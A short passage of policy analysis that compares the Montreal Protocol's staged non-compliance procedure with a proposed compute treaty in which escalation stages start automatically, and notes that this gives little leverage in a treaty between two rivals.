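The weakness of Montreal's staged procedure is that each move to a harsher stage can become a political fight or, as with North Korea's three cautions, take years. A compute treaty could avoid some of this by setting the dates in advance and starting each stage automatically unless the members vote to stop it. A powerful state would then have to persuade others to halt its case, whereas under Montreal's practice the others have to agree to pursue it. This is a safeguard when a treaty has many members, but in a treaty between two rivals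 there is nobody else to persuade, so the later stages could do little more than document which side had stopped answering and when.
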